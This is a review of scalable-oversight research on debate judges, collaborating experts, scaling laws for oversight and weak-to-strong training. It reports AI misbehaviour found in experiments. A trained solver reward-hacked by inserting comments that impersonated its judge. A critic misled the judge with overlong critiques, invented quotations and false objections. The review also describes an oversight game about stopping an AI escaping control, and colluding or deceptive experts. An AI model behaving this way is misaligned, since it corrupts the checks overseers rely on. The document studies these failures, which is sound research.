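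To make the judge models more like people who start out mistaken, Carro and colleagues gave them beliefs about each topic, true for half the judges and false for the other half. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% when its belief was false and rose from 91% to 93% when its belief was true, so the debate moved it further towards the belief it had been given. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%.

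It isn't clear how closely these planted beliefs resemble human ones. The prompt told each model to answer from its assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. If a model that knew the truth kept giving the false answer, researchers can't tell from the answer alone whether the debate failed to persuade it or it was following the first instruction.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had more success with model judges that imitated particular people. On claims about COVID-19, these judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two experiments differ in how far the assigned beliefs overrode the models' existing knowledge. If so, a high score may mostly reflect that knowledge.

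Planted beliefs also affected the results for panels. Most judges started with the true belief in half the panels and with the false belief in the other half. The majority was always as small as possible, two to one or four to three. If every judge had kept its assigned belief, a vote would have been right half the time, however large the panel. The table shows accuracy at the end of each procedure.

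| Procedure | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.8% | 56.3% |
| Vote weighted by confidence, same copies | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| Discussion among copies | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Discussion among copies until they agree | 44.0% | Not tested |
| Discussion among different models | 63.1% | 64.3% |

None of the differences between three and seven judges was significant. Even the panel of seven with weighted votes did not improve, scoring 63.1% before the debate and 62.1% after it.

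Forcing copies of the same model to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the loss came from panels that had started with a correct majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. But in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

The judges who changed their minds help explain the difference. In panels of seven copies of the same model, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The diverse judges also had different invented biographies, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the biographies. Carro and colleagues did not test a vote among diverse judges, which might have worked better than discussion.

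The experiment did not show that any panel matched the debater's own accuracy. Carro and colleagues used general benchmarks, not these questions, to establish that Opus 4.5 was stronger than the judges. Five of the model judges chose the true statement about 85 to 93% of the time unaided, so Opus would presumably have scored far above the best human vote of 65.3%. The debate helped people, but asking Opus directly would probably have been more accurate, provided it answered honestly.

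### Letting the experts settle their disagreement

If judges find debates hard to follow, the debaters could try to reach agreement first. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two strong models identify the point their disagreement depended on, examine the evidence and change their answers if persuaded. A weaker model then read the exchange and gave a verdict.

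They used 620 very difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two experts had initially disagreed, with one of them right. The table shows results averaged across two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| Procedure | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as experts | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 as experts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Separate arguments from each expert | 59.3% | 54.6% |
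| Experts try to agree | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Better expert alone | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Across both pairs, judges were right 62.1% of the time when the experts tried to agree and 49.2% of the time after a debate. Debate more than doubled the judges' unaided score, but in every debate one of the two experts was right, so a judge could have scored 50% by flipping a coin to pick an expert. The debates seem to have narrowed the choice to two answers without helping the judges choose between them.

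The collaborative procedure worked better mainly because the judge had less to decide. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607. The judge's accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on how often the experts agreed on the correct answer. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 did so often enough to beat the better of the two working alone, which is strong synergy between experts. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 together did worse than Claude alone.

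A judge who almost always accepts what the experts agree on can't protect anyone from experts who are both wrong or who cooperate to deceive. Jiang and colleagues assume the experts are generally honest, and they warn about false agreement. Their results also suggest that debate suits stronger judges better. With GPT-4o and Claude as experts, the collaborative procedure beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost by about three points for stronger ones.

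### How oversight changes as the ability gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much weaker an overseer can be. They had many models play four games as both overseer and opponent:

- In debate, the overseer judged two debaters on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.
- In Mafia, a party game, a group of players tried to identify the secret killer among them.
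- In a coding game, the overseer looked for a hidden flaw in a program.
- In a simulated conflict, the overseer tried to stop an AI from escaping a company's control.

They gave each model a rating for each role, using the same formula as chess ratings. They compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, where people choose between models' answers. If one model is rated 400 points above another on Chatbot Arena, people are expected to prefer its answer about 91% of the time.

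In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the coding game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger attackers were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working flaw from the overseer.

A developer might try to bridge a large gap in steps, having each trusted model oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. This is a conjunctive task because every step has to succeed. Suppose overseers and opponents of equal ability each win half their games. An overseer facing an opponent 400 points stronger would win 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two 200-point steps lowers the overall chance to 6%, because each step has only a 24% chance of success. If the overseer instead wins 91% of games between equals, bridging the 400-point gap succeeds 50% of the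 time in one step and 58% in two. Intermediate steps therefore help only if the task gives the overseer a large enough advantage.

Engels and colleagues used their measurements to estimate the chance of success across a 400-point gap with the best number of steps. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the coding game and 9.4% for the simulated conflict. The debate figure can't be compared directly with the others, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The judge is estimated to be less than two percentage points better than chance at this gap.

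These estimates extend straight lines fitted to particular models and simple games, so they don't give the odds of controlling a future system. They also assume that success at one step doesn't affect the next, which would be false if a model that had deceived its overseer became the next overseer.

### Training models with a judge's verdicts

In the experiments described so far, the debaters did not learn from the verdicts. Developers would like to train models on those verdicts, which would give a model many chances to discover what persuades the judge. In an early test, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained models to win debates about stories hidden from the judge, and the judge became more accurate.

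Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used competition-style mathematics problems that the judge could see. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself and did not change during training. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that started slightly below this level but had more room to improve. This model both solved the problems and criticised the solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

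| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the right answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the right answers, but the improvement was only two percentage points. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak later in training with a critic. Without one, the solver's accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising, a pattern called reward hacking. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The stability with a critic would be valuable on tasks without known answers, where developers couldn't see accuracy falling and wouldn't know when to stop.

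A weaker judge helped train a model to outperform the judge at the task. But the model also outperformed the judge without a critic, so debate doesn't explain most of the improvement.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. When Kenton and colleagues set no length limit, its critiques grew long and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. They had to cap critiques at 150 words, which also left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton's team describes a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which training made the solver more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections.

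Extra rounds helped when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Letting the solver reply to the critic then raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, the reply had no clear benefit. In the transcripts, however, the critic invented quotations, and the solver responded with capital letters and accusations.

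In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training with less compute by generating several arguments and keeping those most likely to win. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting the critic's arguments this way added little.

A further test by Kenton and colleagues suggests why better critics may not be enough. They rewarded the critic based on the right answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but it improved much more slowly when its task was to convince the judge of the correct verdict.

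## Experiments that train a stronger model on the labels of weaker ones

When a weak judge rewards a stronger model during training, the judge has to assess every answer the model gives. Weak-to-strong training requires less of the weaker model, which only has to answer a large set of questions itself. Developers then train the stronger model, called the student, to give the same answers. Even without seeing any ground-truth labels, the student can become more accurate than the weaker model.

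### How a student can outperform its labels

Training combines single answers to many different questions, so it can remove errors that would remain after a vote, which combines several answers to one question. Suppose a supervisor labels thousands of scientific statements as true or false and gets 60% right. If its mistakes are random, so that nothing about a statement predicts whether its label is wrong, a stronger model trained on these labels fits them best by giving the right answer a probability of 60% each time. Since that is more than half, the model will choose the right answer every time.

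Now suppose the supervisor mislabels all the statements about chemistry, which make up 40% of the set, and gets everything else right. It is still 60% accurate, but the student can fit the supervisor's labels perfectly by learning to be wrong about chemistry. Real supervisors make both kinds of mistake, and the student's accuracy depends on how many of them it can learn to predict.

### The original design

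Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the experiment in 2023, using a small model to stand in for people who supervise a model more capable than themselves. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, describe its three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, which makes it the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new questions, and train a large model on those labels.
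3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 15 of 30 points, or half the gap.

Burns and colleagues found that students could outperform their supervisors, and that adding a confidence loss to the training helped further. With this loss, the student at first learns only from the supervisor's labels. As training continues, its own current answers gain weight as a second target, so it can keep an answer to which it assigns high probability when the label disagrees. Burns and colleagues attributed the gains to elicitation, meaning that the labels draw out knowledge the student already has from its earlier training.

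### Several supervisors instead of one

Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student on labels from five models, each about a fifth of its size or smaller. In their simplest method, the student tries to match all five sets of labels at once. In their Bayesian method, the student treats the five labels as a small sample and estimates how a larger population of supervisors would split between the possible labels, which makes it less certain when there is little evidence.

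In *EnsemW2S* (2026), Agrawal, Ding and colleagues used a form of boosting. They trained each new supervisor on the mistakes of earlier ones, then had the supervisors generate labels together. They say an earlier attempt with boosting, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), brought limited gains. In the harder *EnsemW2S* tests, the supervisors learned from easy questions and labelled hard ones. This is closer to the real problem, because people can supply correct answers to easy questions.

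Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried to use the stronger model to improve its supervisors. Two copies of the stronger model debated each question for three turns. Four small models then learned to answer the questions using the debate transcripts, each with a different set of debates, and the student trained on the average of their labels.

The table shows accuracy in the three experiments. The single-supervisor columns show results with the best supervisor for Cui and colleagues, and results without debate for Lang and colleagues.

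| Questions | One supervisor | Pooled labels | Student of one | Student of several | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (Cui and colleagues) | 73.1% | Not pooled | 84.3% | 86.6% | 89.8% |
| Hard science (Agrawal and colleagues) | 43.0% | 45.8% | 45.4% | 46.7% | 51.2% |
| Hard qualitative reasoning (Agrawal and colleagues) | 81.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Hard mathematics (Agrawal and colleagues) | 33.0% | 37.0% | 55.9% | 59.7% | 60.9% |
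| Science (Lang and colleagues) | 90.0% | Not reported | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Yes-or-no reading (Lang and colleagues) | 86.0% | Not reported | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| Common-sense reading (Lang and colleagues) | 87.5% | Not reported | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% |

In every row, the student trained on several supervisors' labels beat the single supervisor but fell short of the ceiling. Agrawal and colleagues' student also beat the pooled labels it learned from, in these three tests and in six others. In one of those six, on elementary mathematics, it passed the ceiling by only half a point.

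Adding supervisors accounted for only a small part of the improvement in the first row. The student of one supervisor already scored 11 points higher than that supervisor, and four more supervisors added 2.3 points. Even that gain depended on the confidence loss, since without it the students of five supervisors scored about 83% with either method, the same as the best student of one. With three supervisors and the confidence loss, the simple method scored 83.1%, below the 84.1% from using the best of the three alone, though a gap that small could be chance.

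The student probably did better than a majority vote of its five supervisors would have. That vote would be right about 85% of the time if the supervisors' errors were independent. But any two of them gave the same answer on roughly 75% of questions, compared with 59% for independent models with the same accuracy. By the formula for effective votes, the five were equivalent to about two independent voters, so their vote would probably have scored well below 85%.

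Results were less reliable when the student had to write its answers. Cui and colleagues also had models pick out details, such as a restaurant's name, from requests to a home assistant. Some students trained on a single supervisor's labels did worse than that supervisor. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best supervisor scored 0.680, the Bayesian student trained on all five supervisors' labels scored 0.721, and the ceiling was 0.748. The best version of the simple method scored 0.716, too close to the Bayesian score to show which method is better.

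Agrawal and colleagues' students had an advantage because they also trained on the easy questions with correct answers. A student trained only on those questions scored 45.4% on hard science, so one supervisor's labels added nothing and the pooled labels added about one point. On hard mathematics, that student scored 49.0%, and adding the pooled labels raised the score to 59.7%, even though the pool was right only 37% of the time. Presumably the wrong labels were spread over several options, so the right answer was still the most common label.

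In the experiment by Lang and colleagues, debate with a single supervisor improved the student by only 0.2 points. Four supervisors that read the same debates added at most another 0.1. Most of the gain appeared when each supervisor read different debates, so variety in what they read seems to have mattered more than their number. But accuracy jumped between three and four supervisors and then levelled off, whereas averaging should help most with the first few members. With differences of about one point, some of this pattern may be due to chance. Without knowing the accuracy of the pooled labels, we can't tell whether the student corrected its supervisors' errors or just learned from more accurate labels.

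The fourth task, predicting which of two responses people preferred, shows that the share of the gap recovered can be misleading. The student recovered 70% of the gap, the second-highest figure of the four tasks. But the supervisor scored 48.8% and the student 50.2%, when random guessing would score 50%. The larger model learned almost nothing about these preferences even when trained on correct labels, scoring 50.8%.

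### The most accurate supervisor may not be the most useful

Suppose a student model predicts house prices from floor area alone, and can be trained on labels from either of two supervisors. The first overprices large houses, and the student learns to do the same because this error depends on floor area. The second makes bigger errors, but they depend on the colour of the front door, which is unrelated to floor area. The student doesn't see door colour, so these errors average out in training, and it learns more from the second supervisor even though that supervisor is less accurate.

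Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, turned this idea into an exact condition. They divide the error in the pooled labels into a part the student can express, which it copies, and a part it cannot, which it drops. The student has a limitation of its own, since some of the truth may also be beyond what it can express, such as the effect of a house's age on its price. It beats its pooled supervisors when the error it drops is larger than the truth it misses:

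‖*Qe*‖² > ‖*Qf*‖²

Here *e* is the error in the pooled labels, *f* is the truth, *Q* keeps only the part that the student cannot express, and the bars with the square mean the average squared size.

A more accurate supervisor can produce a less accurate student. Suppose the part of the truth that the student misses adds 1 to its squared error. Supervisor A has a squared error of 5, all of which the student can reproduce. Supervisor B has a squared error of 8, of which the student can reproduce only 1. The student's error is then 1 + 5 = 6 when trained on A's labels, which is worse than A's own error, and 1 + 1 = 2 when trained on B's.

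If the student can express every truth and every error, both sides of the condition are zero, and it copies its supervisors exactly. So a more flexible student is not always better. Training time can matter too. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, 2025) found that a student with plenty of data corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if it trains too long. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports recovering the entire gap for some models.

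A developer cannot identify the most useful supervisor only from where supervisors disagree. Li and Cai constructed two situations with different correct labels, in which each of two supervisors gives the same labels both times. The student does better than the first supervisor and worse than the second in one situation, and the reverse happens in the other. The developer therefore needs some correct labels to tell the situations apart. The number needed depends partly on how many supervisors there are, but not on how many features the student uses.

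The proof covers squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels, such as a model whose features stay fixed while only its last layer trains. It doesn't cover training a whole language model. Li and Cai tested the theory only on synthetic data and leave open how often accuracy and usefulness diverge in practice.

### Similarity between supervisor and student

If a supervisor and a student know the same things and make the same mistakes, the labels give the student little new information and little basis for rejecting the errors. *Discrepancies Are Virtue* (Dong, 2025) derives a version of this for random label error. The student inherits the error where its features overlap with the supervisor's. Outside that overlap, the error shrinks with more labels, so a student with 100 relevant features and 10,000 labels would keep only about 1% of it.

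*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on language models. Its measure of similarity is 0 if two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and higher if they agree more often. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The researchers paired four small supervisors with three larger students on 15 tasks and measured similarity before training.

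Students gained less on tasks where they more closely resembled their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. Part of this reflects differences in accuracy between supervisor and student. When Goel and colleagues allowed for those differences, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but was still clear. They did not show that similarity causes the smaller gains, which would require making a model less similar without changing its ability.

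They also checked whether elicitation could explain everything the students learned. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, students were right 71.9% of the time, so they did not repeat most of their supervisors' mistakes. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues conclude that students also learned things from their supervisors that training on correct labels had not drawn out. Some of the 42.2% may be noise, since training the same model twice would also change some of its answers.

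This means the usual ceiling is too low. On average, supervisors scored 79.2%, students 82.5% and ceiling models 86.3%. A student that combined all the knowledge in the supervisor and the ceiling model would have scored 89.2%. Students recovered just under half the gap between their supervisors and the usual ceiling, but only a third of the gap to the higher one.

Finding dissimilar supervisors may be getting harder. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by their accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions, then measured how similar each model was to those in its group that came from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues have no firm explanation for the trend.

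The same study found that models used only to judge answers, with no training involved, also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

### Whether the student already had the ability

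All these experiments rely on correct labels that would be missing in the situation they imitate. Supervisors learn from correct labels before they label anything, and researchers use more correct labels to measure the performance of the student and its ceiling. A developer without them could not calculate how much of the gap the student had recovered or see that it had trained for too long. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are only an analogy for people supervising a superhuman model.

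The student may also have had most of the ability from the start. Correct answers to easy questions were enough to bring it to 49% on Agrawal and colleagues' hard mathematics questions, well above the supervisors' 37%. Its final score of 59.7% is therefore weak evidence of how well the supervisors could judge hard mathematics. Training the student would not make the supervisors any better at checking its answers, so a developer would still need another way to find its remaining mistakes.

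Human supervisors may also make mistakes that are easier for the student model to copy. A model that has read a great deal of human writing can probably predict common misconceptions quite well. By Li and Cai's reasoning, the student would learn these errors along with the truth because it can express them. A small model's mistakes may be harder for a larger model to predict. If so, experiments that use small models as supervisors would make weak-to-strong training look more effective than it would be with human supervisors.
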